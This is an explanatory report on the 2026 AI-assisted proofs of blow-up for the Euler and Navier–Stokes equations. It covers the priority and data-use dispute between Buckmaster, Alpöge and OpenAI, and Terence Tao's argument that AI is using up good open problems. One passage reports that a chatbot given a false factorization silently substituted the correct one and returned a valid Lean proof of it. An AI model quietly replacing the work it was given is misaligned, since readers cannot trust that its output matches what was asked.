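The aim is to make u_hi large while keeping f_hi tiny. Most of the growth comes from the existing flow, which amplifies the new oscillation exponentially. The enlarged oscillation then amplifies another one at a still higher frequency. Tao (2026) wrote in a Mastodon post that there is "barely any feedback" from the fast waves to the slow ones, which keeps the process under control. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if each is short enough, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. In the limit the flow blows up. But in the 2023 result, the small forces added up to a rough one, which the prize rules exclude.

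### A year of work and a garbled rumor

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on this last obstacle for about a year. By Buckmaster's account, they made slow progress for most of that time, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On August 15 they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid driven by small differences in density. They verified the proof in Lean on August 22. The dates come only from Buckmaster, but the pair have published their Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that they were first to obtain the forced Euler result.

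Buckmaster called the work a purely personal collaboration, with no institutional agreement and no official involvement by either man's employer. He said he paid for his group's AI tools, including a large OpenAI bill, out of his own research funds. On his account, OpenAI was competing with two mathematicians rather than with Anthropic, although one of them worked there and both were using OpenAI's products.

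OpenAI thought otherwise because of a rumor. On Tuesday, September 1, its staff heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of public posts, includes an attempt by Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, to find the source. Glazer had first heard the story third-hand from an OpenAI employee, with Anthropic as the solver of one problem. By Wednesday it was two problems. None of the people spreading it at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the company. Glazer later learned that the original version had Claude proving both the Navier–Stokes and Hodge conjectures true. (The Hodge conjecture, another of the seven, concerns the geometry of shapes defined by polynomials.)

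The rumor became public when Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicted on X that Anthropic would announce a solution to Navier–Stokes. His post drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. Two coincidences made the prediction more believable. Tao had just published a hypothetical account of an AI solving the problem, although he knew of no such solution, and Anthropic had just formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

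The rumor mixed together two projects. Anthropic's was the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is unrelated to Navier–Stokes. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Anthropic did not settle an open problem. It put a long and difficult proof into a form that Lean could check.

Nearly every detail of the rumor was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had found a breakdown in a related equation, not a proof that flows stay smooth, and they had not solved a Millennium problem. If OpenAI's staff heard the version that Glazer traced, it would have pointed them toward proving that flows stay smooth (statements A and B), but the proof they eventually got was of a breakdown. Buckmaster suspected a more specific leak. He wrote that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Neither man has named that person or said exactly what OpenAI learned.

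### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI's account agrees with Buckmaster's on the most important point, that the rumor prompted the search. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X. On September 1 the company set its new model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The first breakthrough came on the Euler equations, the easier problem, which about 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Their blow-up needed no outside force.

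The group of about 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof could read a stored copy of the internet. During the search, staff switched the group to a version of the model that had been trained further. The agents found the proof on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after launch. Formalizing it in Lean took 17 hours and was finished on September 6.

In the flow that the agents constructed, a smooth force acts on fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape that OpenAI compares to spaghetti. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the speed can grow without bound while the energy stays finite. For instance, if the speed doubles each time the volume of the core falls to an eighth, the energy in the core halves. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of blow-up, gives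 the length of OpenAI's manuscript as 166 pages, with another 57 for the Euler result.

Lean certifies the theorem, but not the 166-page written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code and found differences. At one step, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean proof uses five. At another, both the bound and the reasoning behind it differ. This can happen because an AI model translating a proof into Lean can repair or replace it. When Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a false factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², it returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). They accept that the theorem is true and do not claim to have found an error in OpenAI's written proof, but they argue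 that human referees still have to check it.

The cost estimates measure different things. OpenAI counted 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion output tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) across all the problems it tried, including 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes. Willison multiplied the 300 billion tokens by the public price of GPT‑6 Astra and got $15 million. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, company representatives said at a news conference that a customer would have paid the same amount for a similar effort. At that rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. Both figures are customer prices, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the $1 million prize that OpenAI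 has said it will not claim.

### Two different theorems

In his statement of September 7, Buckmaster announced blow-up with a smooth force for three systems: Euler, Boussinesq, and the equation for a fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled the porous case. None of the three systems includes friction, the term in Navier–Stokes that might prevent a blow-up. Buckmaster had not solved Navier–Stokes and did not claim to, but many people believed he had already proved the theorem that OpenAI announced. A post on X with 347,000 views linked to his statement under the news that Navier–Stokes was solved.

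Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they had a fourth result, for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but held it back because Lean had not finished checking it. Tao, who had discussed the ideas with Buckmaster by telephone, thought the method had a good chance of extending to the full equations. OpenAI got to Navier–Stokes first, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were close, and getting there did not require a new approach. Quanta Magazine reports that Fefferman considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa "the heroes of the story". Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

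The two Euler results also differ in that Buckmaster and Alpöge used a smooth force, while OpenAI's agents used none. A blow-up without a force is the stronger result, because the forced problem includes the case where the force is zero. OpenAI nevertheless congratulated the pair and recognized their priority on the forced Euler result, which they had proved more than two weeks before OpenAI began its own effort.

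### The calls of September 6

Buckmaster made the first contact. On Thursday, September 3, after a colleague passed on the rumor, he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the work was personal and that he and Alpöge would soon publish it. His email, which he later published in full, did not name the problem. In the reply, as Buckmaster quotes it, the mathematician asked for details "to avoid competing here" and offered computing resources. OpenAI's agents had been running for two days by then. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week.

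They spoke sooner, on Sunday, September 6, when Buckmaster had two calls with the OpenAI mathematician and Bubeck. Alpöge was not on the calls. According to OpenAI, its staff had believed the rumor that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes until the calls, when they learned that the result was about Euler. Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had a proof of forced blow-up for Navier–Stokes. The word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing that route.

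By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI first told him that it had simply given its model the problem statement. He learned later in the conversation that a team had been involved, that it had started with the unforced problem and had tried easier ones first, and that Codex had written the prompt he had seen. In its published description of the search, OpenAI also says that staff steered the agents throughout, so their involvement is no longer in dispute.

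Buckmaster reported two offers. In the first, he and Alpöge would release their Euler result, and OpenAI would release the Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found the proof. He wrote that Bubeck twice asked that Alpöge be removed as an author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster wrote that when he refused and said he would go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" and then warned that the other side did not have to be nice to him.

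Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" and wrote that he had followed academic norms. OpenAI said it had approached the pair to offer a joint announcement that would recognize their priority, and had also offered to show them all its prompts. Altman's account on X partly supports Buckmaster's. He wrote that OpenAI had been willing to let the pair publish first and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten proof. He said it had been hard to make the same offer to Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who, according to Altman, did not want to coordinate with OpenAI anyway.

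Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI offered authorship to Buckmaster but not to Alpöge, and that Alpöge's employer was a reason. The account of the threatening remarks, however, rests on Buckmaster's statement, and no recording or transcript has come out. Alpöge has written that he overheard a loud conversation from the hallway, including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. His recollection supports Buckmaster's, but as a co-author he is not a neutral witness.

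Buckmaster did not reply when Bubeck asked to talk again on Monday. At 11:58 that night, he posted the three results and his account of what had happened. He had wanted to wait weeks longer, and he apologized for the state of the Euler paper. OpenAI published its proof the next day.

### The question about Codex

The most serious issue Buckmaster raised was about data. He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. On the call, he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had been trained on them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He wrote that he asked again about training and got no answer. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone, but many people who shared his statement left that sentence out.

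OpenAI's answer became firmer within about a day. Its announcement on September 8 denied that any researcher or agent had seen the pair's work before they released it, or that anyone had accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. The company added that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. In a post on X, Alpöge gave OpenAI credit for admitting this. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes what the company had told The New York Times by Wednesday evening, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

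OpenAI's second answer is more certain than its first but covers less. The first was about any use of OpenAI's products by either man, while the second is only about Buckmaster's Codex prompts since early July. Those two months include August 15, when the pair got their main results, so if the statement is accurate, the breakthrough did not leak through his prompts. The statement does not cover most of the year in which the pair were developing the approach, or anything Alpöge typed. OpenAI has not explained publicly what it checked between the two statements.

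Buckmaster pointed out that OpenAI had begun training the new model on August 28, after he and Alpöge had their result. Their drafts therefore existed in time to be used in training, but the timing does not show that OpenAI used them. Axios reported that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Live Science could not establish which terms applied to Buckmaster. He has called for an independent investigation.

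The proofs themselves offer only weak clues. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said in a press briefing that the model had solved Euler by completely different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. After starting to read the proof, Alpöge thought it looked closer to another Euler argument, which he and Buckmaster had not published.

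A similar method would not prove a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their program, and the agents could read stored web pages. Statements C and D also mention a force, so any agents assigned to them had reason to look for work on forcing. Buckmaster doubts that a model could get from the problem statement to this route in a few days. His doubt carries weight because he knows the field, but he was judging the abilities of a model he had never used. OpenAI holds the full records of the prompts and the training data, which could settle the question.

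### Blow-up without a force, November 2026

Buckmaster and Alpöge did not stop at forced equations. On November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, announced two new proofs from them, both produced with heavy use of AI and both with Lean versions. Matei Coiculescu was a third author on the Euler proof. With these, someone had proved blow-up in all four cases:

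| | With a smooth outside force | Without a force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no viscosity) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, released September 7 | OpenAI, released September 8; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November |
| Navier–Stokes (with viscosity) | OpenAI, released September 8 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

OpenAI's Euler result was easy to overlook in September because the company presented it as a step toward the prize problem. It had a Lean version of its own and came more than two months before the November paper, which was therefore not the first proof that the unforced Euler equations can blow up. The two theorems differ slightly. OpenAI's concerns a flow in unlimited space that starts as zero outside some bounded region, while the November theorem concerns periodic flows. The November paper's bibliography lists Buckmaster's statement of September 7 but neither of OpenAI's manuscripts.

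Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, start from a simple steady flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, and build on it with waves that Craik and Criminale described in 1986. Such a wave has the form

```
w(t, x) = a(t) F(k(t)·x),   with a·k = 0
```

where F is a repeating profile, the vector k gives the direction and frequency of the ripples, and the vector a gives the direction and strength of the motion. Because a is perpendicular to k, the fluid moves along the ripples and never across them, so the wave does not disturb itself. The background flow turns k and a over time, and for a while this makes the wave grow enormously. The wave also ends up pointing in the right direction to amplify the next one, at a higher frequency. This is the Madrid cascade again, with different building blocks.

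In the September work, a force could absorb the small errors that each new wave leaves behind. The November work had no force to absorb them, and a correction added to a flow that amplifies everything can easily grow out of control. The three mathematicians solved this by working from both ends of the time interval. They required each correction to return every particle of fluid, to a first approximation, to the final position it would have had without the correction, and then found the starting velocity that achieves this. The errors shrink to zero in the limit, leaving a smooth starting flow that breaks down without a force.

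The breakdown is subtler than in OpenAI's vortex, where the speed becomes infinite. Here the fluid's speed stays bounded, but its vorticity, a measure of how fast it spins locally, becomes infinite at one point. This is possible because vorticity depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. For example, a ripple with a speed of only 1/100 that repeats 10,000 times per unit of length has velocity gradients of around 100 or more. Mathematicians count infinite vorticity as a blow-up too, since no smooth solution can continue past the moment it occurs.

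The three also thank Anthropic "for supporting the collaboration from which this paper grew," so the company had some part in the work by November. This is hard to reconcile with Buckmaster's description in September of a project with no institutional involvement, unless the support began later. They do not describe the support or give a date for it, so the arrangement in August is unclear.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorem answers the Navier–Stokes question in the form most experts had pictured, showing that a viscous fluid can blow up without an outside force. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This method is closer to the computer-assisted work of Hou and Luo than to the forcing program. Scientific American had reported in September that it was unclear whether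 anyone could extend the forcing method to a fluid with no outside force. Tao considered the pair's overall strategy clear but wrote that the paper still needed work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

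## Tao's argument that good problems are being used up

On September 8, the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Terence Tao posted a four-message thread on the social network Mastodon. Tao (2026) began with his recent remark about the "non-renewable" mining of good open problems. He conceded that a shortage sounds odd, since anyone can ask infinitely many questions, and explained how good problems could still run short.

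The remark probably goes back to a September 3 post, which Muffett (2026) reproduces in *Douglas Adams in 1978 predicted Terence Tao’s role as Vroomfondel*. In the post, Tao credited a blog post by Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medalist, with the idea that "automated strip-mining" of open problems could destroy the ecosystem that produces new techniques, new problems and new mathematicians. Tao compared this to digging up an archaeological site with excavators, which brings out the treasures but destroys the surroundings that gave them much of their meaning.

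Also on September 3, Tao wrote a six-part case study of how an AI solution could damage a field, using Navier–Stokes as his example. OpenAI's agents were already working on the problem, but the company had not announced the search. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), in the fifth part Tao imagines a company that runs the whole search internally, using an autonomous system with enormous computing power, and keeps the process private. The problem is solved, but mathematics gains almost nothing. OpenAI also ran its search internally, but it published a long written proof, a Lean proof and an outline of how staff had managed the agents.

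The thread of September 8 generalizes from that case. It has six steps, which need different kinds of support:

| Step | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Good open problems are few, although possible questions are infinite | Observation | Some agreement on what makes a problem good |
| Fields find good problems through their difficulty landscape | Observation | Difficulty being a useful guide to what people will learn |
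| AI has flattened the landscape in many areas and shows no clear boundary of its own | Observation, as of September 2026 | Rapid change in the models, and companies keeping their failures private |
| Promising problems become the scarce resource | Partly a prediction | Good problems disappearing faster than new ones arrive |
| A rumor about a project can set off a race to finish it | Observation from one case | Companies continuing to act as OpenAI did |
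| Mathematicians stop sharing promising ideas | Prediction | The risk of losing a project outweighing the help that sharing brings |

### Why an infinite supply can run short

Tao compares good problems to drinking water. A country surrounded by ocean can still run out of drinking water, because most of the world's water is undrinkable. Similarly, anyone can produce new open problems at will. Tao's example is finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi. That position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and every known method of finding the digit would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The problem is open because nobody knows the digit, but finding it would lead to no other results.

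Tao considers a problem worthless in this sense if it has no connection to other questions, or if it is so easy or so hopeless with known techniques that nobody learns anything from trying. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) quotes his explanation that pure mathematicians pose problems mostly because past attempts to solve such problems, and then to digest the solutions, have moved the field forward, rather than because they badly want the answers. Tao made the same point about the Millennium problems when he called them "lighthouses" that attract people's efforts to one place, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine took from The New York Times.

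In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk from the first half of 2026, Tao separates a project's explicit goal from its implicit ones. The explicit goal is to prove the conjecture. The implicit goals are to learn how the proof connects to earlier work, which technique overcomes which difficulty, what other uses a new technique might have and what to ask next. The people involved and their readers also get better at solving problems. Mathematicians seldom had to state these implicit goals because nobody could prove the conjecture without making progress on them, but an AI system can.

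This is why Tao writes, in the passage Baker quotes, that solving a problem too early with AI alone, particularly without full openness about the process, can become "a net negative" for mathematics. The answer can do harm because it takes away the reason to do the work that would have been worth more.

Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, shares much of Tao's unease but not his fear that good problems will run out. His notebooks hold dozens of problems he would like to solve and that publicly available models cannot, and he writes that if AI solved those, it would be "relatively easy" to think of harder ones. This does not refute Tao, because a harder problem is not necessarily a better one, as the digit of pi shows. The notebooks are better evidence, because they presumably contain problems that an experienced mathematician finds worth the trouble. They suggest that one person can still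 have a supply of good problems that public models cannot solve. They are weak evidence about the internal models, which produced most of the summer's headlines.

### How a field finds its good problems

Nearly all possible problems are worthless, so mathematicians need a way to find the worthwhile ones. Tao's answer is that they use the difficulty landscape, a field's shared sense of which questions are trivial, which take real effort and which are hopeless with its current tools. The promising problems tend to lie where effort is just beginning to produce results. Tao held this view before the current dispute. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Hardest Problems in Mathematics, Physics & the Future of AI*, that anyone can make a problem arbitrarily difficult, and that the interesting ones lie "just on the boundary" of what mathematicians can do easily.

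Good new tools have always made whole classes of hard problems easy. But earlier tools also had limits that mathematicians could locate, and new problems appeared at those limits. Tao's work on fluids, done long before the thread, is an example.

The tool in this case is the energy method. Without an outside force, friction steadily drains a fluid's energy of motion and nothing replaces it, so a blow-up has to happen within a fixed budget. Suppose a flow reproduces itself at half the size and twice the speed, then does so again, and so on without end. The equations permit each such copy, because if u(x, t) solves them without a force, so does

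```
u_λ(x, t) = λ u(λx, λ²t)
```

for any positive number λ. In d dimensions, the copy has λ^(2−d) times the energy of the original, and friction drains λ^(2−d) times as much from it. Take λ = 2. In two dimensions the factor is 1, so every stage costs as much energy as the one before, and a finite budget pays for only finitely many stages. In three dimensions the factor is 1/2. The costs are then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, so the budget can cover infinitely many stages.

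Mathematicians proved decades ago that smooth flows in two dimensions stay smooth, using energy bounds that are too weak to prove the same in three. In 2014 Tao showed that no proof of smoothness in three dimensions can rely only on the energy law and the standard estimates. He replaced the term (u·∇)u in the Navier–Stokes equations with an averaged version that obeys the same energy law and estimates, then constructed a smooth flow that blows up under the altered equations. A proof that used only the energy law and those estimates would also apply to the altered equations, where its conclusion is false.

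The limit of the tool raised the question of whether a real fluid could do the same thing. Tao proposed looking for a flow that works like a machine and builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which then builds another. In June 2025 people in the Lean community's online chat were still discussing the idea. One did not know whether anyone had followed it up, but thought Lean could help keep track of the machine's many components and error bounds. The blow-up proofs of 2026 used other methods. Someone could still try to build the machine, but no longer to settle Navier–Stokes, and Tao worries about losing that kind of motive.

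### Why AI shows no clear boundary

In his third post, Tao argues that AI, unlike earlier tools, has no visible limit. He writes that it has flattened the landscape in many areas, and that there are "no clear frontiers" between the problems it can solve and those it cannot. He acknowledges that problems can be arbitrarily hard and that some are undecidable, meaning that no method can settle them, but he complains that nobody can tell where the hard ones begin. He says this is because the technology changes fast and AI companies refuse to disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions.

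The events of 2026 support the first cause. On January 17 Tao (2026) could still write that AI had made a fair number of contributions to the Erdős problems, but that they were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end". He saw no sign that the typical problem on the list was within reach. Around the same time, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt described limits that varied by subject. He guessed that people in optimization were getting more out of the models, and said that in algebraic geometry and number theory the models were "just not that good".

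Models soon passed the boundary Litt had described. The unit-distance proof of May and the zeta-function result of August belong to number theory, and the Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry. Litt had also suggested that models do better where writing code can help, such as in the search for a counterexample to an inequality. That fits the Jacobian counterexample, which a few lines of Python can check, but not the unit-distance proof. A student who began a doctorate in January and chose number theory because the models were weak there would have had to reconsider within the first year.

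The charge that companies hide their failures is only partly fair. It fits OpenAI's ten results of August 1, since nobody outside the company knows how many other problems its model failed to solve. But Google DeepMind's Aletheia project reported how many problems it had tried as well as its successes, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis without success. OpenAI also said it had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and it announced a solution to only one. These disclosures mostly lack the detail a mathematician would want, such as where an attempt got stuck and whether a different idea could have made it work.

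Even complete disclosure would not restore the kind of boundary Tao has in mind. His 2014 result is a theorem about every possible proof of a certain type, so it will always hold. A list of failed attempts describes one model with one budget in one month, and it would help people choose problems only until a stronger model made it out of date. The companies could therefore remove the second cause by publishing more, but the first would remain as long as the models keep improving quickly.

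### From scarce problems to secret ones

If AI can solve most problems that people would naturally pick, and nobody knows which ones it can't, a promising problem becomes more valuable than a solution. Tao calls identifying one "the scarce and precious resource". Whether the supply of promising problems shrinks depends on how many new ones each solution creates.

Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 100 good open problems, that people solve ten a year, and that each solution suggests one new good problem. The stock stays at 100. If AI solves 50 a year and each of its solutions also suggests one new problem, the stock stays at 100 however fast AI works. But if each suggests only 0.4 of a problem on average, the field loses 50 problems a year and gains 20, so the stock runs out in a little over three years. Tao's conclusion therefore requires more than speed. AI solutions must also suggest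 fewer new problems than human ones do, or people must take so long to understand them that the new problems arrive too late.

The two best-known AI results before September both led to further work. Other mathematicians reused techniques related to the unit-distance proof within days, and the Jacobian counterexample quickly yielded whole families of further examples. But both results were short or clear enough for experts to analyze quickly. Tao's warning applies more strongly to long proofs whose origin stays hidden.

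Tao has recent, direct evidence of a race. He wrote that "even the rumor" of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its full potential, and OpenAI has confirmed that a rumor prompted its Navier–Stokes search. The case fits the rest of his argument less well. Navier–Stokes had been on a public list with a million-dollar prize since 2000, so nobody needed a leak to identify it as promising. The rumor was useful to OpenAI because it suggested that somebody had just succeeded, and so that the time might be right. A better example would be an obscure question that one team had recognized as fruitful and that a company took up after hearing about it.

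Buckmaster and Alpöge continued their original project despite the race, and on November 20 Tao announced their proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force, the version most experts had pictured. They are an unusual pair, though, because one works at Anthropic and both relied heavily on AI. A doctoral student who lost a thesis problem in the same way might not recover as well.

Tao concludes that the incentives "may now be pointing" toward keeping promising directions secret, which would reverse centuries of open science. This is a tentative forecast about how people will behave. A mathematician who shares an idea gets help, criticism and perhaps a collaborator, but risks someone else finishing first. Secrecy makes sense if the expected loss from being beaten is larger than the benefit of sharing. The tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $6.5 million, which suggests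 that few ideas are worth pursuing on that scale. The August results suggest that the risk is greater, because if a successful search costs about $200, a company has little need to choose which rumors to follow.

### Whether AI could find good problems itself

An obvious reply to Tao is that AI systems will learn to pose good problems as well as solve them. If finding promising problems is now the bottleneck, the companies have a strong reason to work on it.

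In the spring, before he wrote the thread, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* that it is hard to judge whether an idea will be fruitful, because that "depends on the future" and on which ideas a culture happens to adopt. Base ten, for example, is useful largely because everyone else uses it. For this reason, he said, models may never learn to judge ideas through reinforcement learning, as they can learn to solve more localized problems. A proof checker can immediately reward a model for a correct proof, but it may take decades to find out whether a problem was a good one.

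He illustrated this with the planets. Kepler used data on only six planets to fit a law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, and the law turned out to be correct. Johann Bode later fitted a pattern to the distances alone. It predicted a planet between Mars and Jupiter, and first Uranus and then the asteroid Ceres fitted it, but Neptune did not, and the pattern turned out to be a coincidence. For a while, nobody could have told from the data that Kepler's law would lead to Newton's theory of gravity and Bode's pattern would lead nowhere. In June, the blurb of a video reposted in New Savanna's *Terence Tao Explains The Math Behind AI* (2026) summed up his position more bluntly as the view that AI systems still cannot ask a genuinely new question.

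This reply is weaker than it looks, because human mathematicians do not know the future either. They develop a sense of which problems are promising by studying which ones were fruitful in the past, and an AI model can read the same history. By the end of August there was also some evidence against the blurb. Anthropic's Claude, told to work on the Riemann hypothesis, instead improved a bound that nobody had asked it about. It found a problem it could make progress on close to one it could not solve, which is a large part of what a good mathematician does when choosing a problem. The blurb's "cannot" is therefore too strong, although one case does not show that models can do this reliably, and the bound was an old one in a well-studied field.

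Tao could give a better answer based on his definition. He values a problem for what people learn by working on it. An AI system that posed an excellent question and solved it an hour later would add a theorem without giving anyone a reason to spend a year thinking about the question. To meet Tao's worry, the system would have to find questions that are good for people and then leave them unsolved, or at least solve them in a way that people could learn from. Someone who cares only about the theorems has no reason to accept this condition, and better models will not settle that disagreement because it is about what mathematics is for.

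### How Tao's view moved between March and September

Six months before the thread, Tao was one of the AI companies' most useful allies. On March 4 he appeared with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, at a mathematics institute at UCLA. A summary by OpenAI (2026) lists among their topics how AI could help with "long-tail" problems, the many lesser questions that few people have time for. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes Tao as saying at a conference at the institute that AI now "saves more time than it wastes". In September 2024 he had compared an earlier OpenAI model to a mediocre graduate student. By March 2026 he was using AI to search the literature, write code and make plots, and because testing an idea now took little effort, he could try "crazier things".

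In April Tao told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would soon be able to "solve thousands of problems at once" and study the results statistically. By September his tone had changed a good deal, and he was comparing the bulk solving of problems to strip-mining. The two statements are compatible if mathematicians do this work and publish everything, including the failures, which a statistical study also needs.

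Tao had already expressed doubts in an earlier thread, where he compared AI to the automobile, which made travel faster but damaged towns that people used to be able to cross on foot. Faster cars did not solve that problem, and towns needed planning and traffic rules. According to a summary on daily.dev, he concluded that mathematics should build separate infrastructure for machines, such as large collections of challenge problems with machine-checked answers, and protect what is "walkable" about the subject. In another post, Tao described a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance. First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had posed as a challenge, drew more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check and digest.

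The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes Tao's talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, held in Philadelphia at the end of July. He asked the audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to consider what they wanted from mathematics. He divided problem solving into stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept it and want to use it, and finally getting it into textbooks, where engineers and physicists will find it. AI is fairly good at the first two stages but much less help with the later ones. He said that mathematicians used to rely on outcomes to show the value of their work, and that this worked until there was a way to "automate outcomes without process".

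He also pointed out that much of AI's success in mathematics comes from those textbooks, which gave the models centuries of work on definitions and theories to learn from. If people stop digesting results, future models will have less good material too. The companies therefore have a reason to care about the later stages even if they care only about their models.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) called the talk cautiously optimistic. Tao compared the moment to the crisis of the early twentieth century, when paradoxes forced mathematicians to rebuild the foundations of their subject, which made it stronger. OpenAI's agents solved one of the remaining Millennium problems within weeks of the article, which was published in August and had described those problems as out of AI's reach.

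At the congress in July, Tao described a shortage of people to digest the many proofs being produced. By the September thread, his concern was a shortage of good problems. The idea that choosing problems would become the scarce skill was already in Nicholson's account from March, where it was encouraging because it left mathematicians with the most interesting part of the work. Tao now saw the same scarcity as a weakness, because a well-chosen problem is easy to copy and anyone who hears about it can put a thousand agents on it.

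### What Tao did not say

Tao did not present his warning as part of a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, though news coverage often has. The opening post of his thread and the post about rumors name neither company, and the second refers only to "AI companies". The sentence about a rumor plainly fits OpenAI, which had described its own search that day. It fits Anthropic less well, since Buckmaster had said the company had no official part in his work with Alpöge.

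The idea of a contest between two companies came mostly from the events around the thread, in which Alpöge's job at Anthropic kept coming up. Some mathematicians also saw one. Baker wrote that OpenAI had seemingly spent the money only "to establish marketplace dominance over their commercial rivals". Tao's argument does not depend on a rivalry. A company with no competitors could use up good problems just as fast, although it would have less reason to hurry when it heard a rumor.

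In his September 3 post, Tao wrote that it "may become necessary" to put some classes of problems off-limits to automated solvers, but he did not call for a ban on AI in mathematics. He has also proposed labeling some problems "analysis-required". Muffett, a software engineer, ridiculed the idea of off-limits problems as a demarcation dispute, a quarrel between trade unions over whose members may do a job, and likened it to calls for "AI Kill Switches". But Tao admitted that such a rule would be hard to enforce, and he had in mind social pressure, like that against spoiling new films. In exchange, he wanted to open other classes of problems to AI.

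Many readers saw only a shortened version of the thread. Willison's version, posted early on September 9, joins the first sentence of the opening post to the last part of the third. It keeps the mining, the rumor and the threat to open science, but omits the drinking water, the digit of pi and the lack of a boundary between what AI can and cannot do. It also omits Tao's complaint that companies hide their failures, the only cause in his argument that they could remove on their own.

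## The companies' case for solving open problems

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on record as replying to Tao's thread, but both have explained, mostly when announcing results, why they set their models to work on open problems. Their reasons overlap, and the companies differ more in who does the work. OpenAI runs its searches as company projects, while much of the mathematics people credit to Anthropic came from one employee, Levent Alpöge, who posted it on his own account.

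### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI needs hard tests for its models. A model that answers a known question correctly may only be repeating what it has read, as OpenAI found in October 2025, when its ten "new" Erdős solutions turned out to be in published papers. Nobody can look up the answer to an open problem. Tests with known answers are also getting too easy. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions, up from 72.5% for GPT‑5.5. Scores that high leave little room to distinguish between strong models. In August OpenAI wrote that it continues to evaluate its models on open research problems during development, and the unit-distance proof came from such an evaluation.

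A private test would be enough for that purpose, but OpenAI publishes because it thinks people outside the company should know what is coming. When it released the Navier–Stokes proof, it said it was important to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and added that its mission may require "more deliberate choices" about that pace. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It said it had discussed internally how to tell mathematicians, so as to "prepare and adapt the field".

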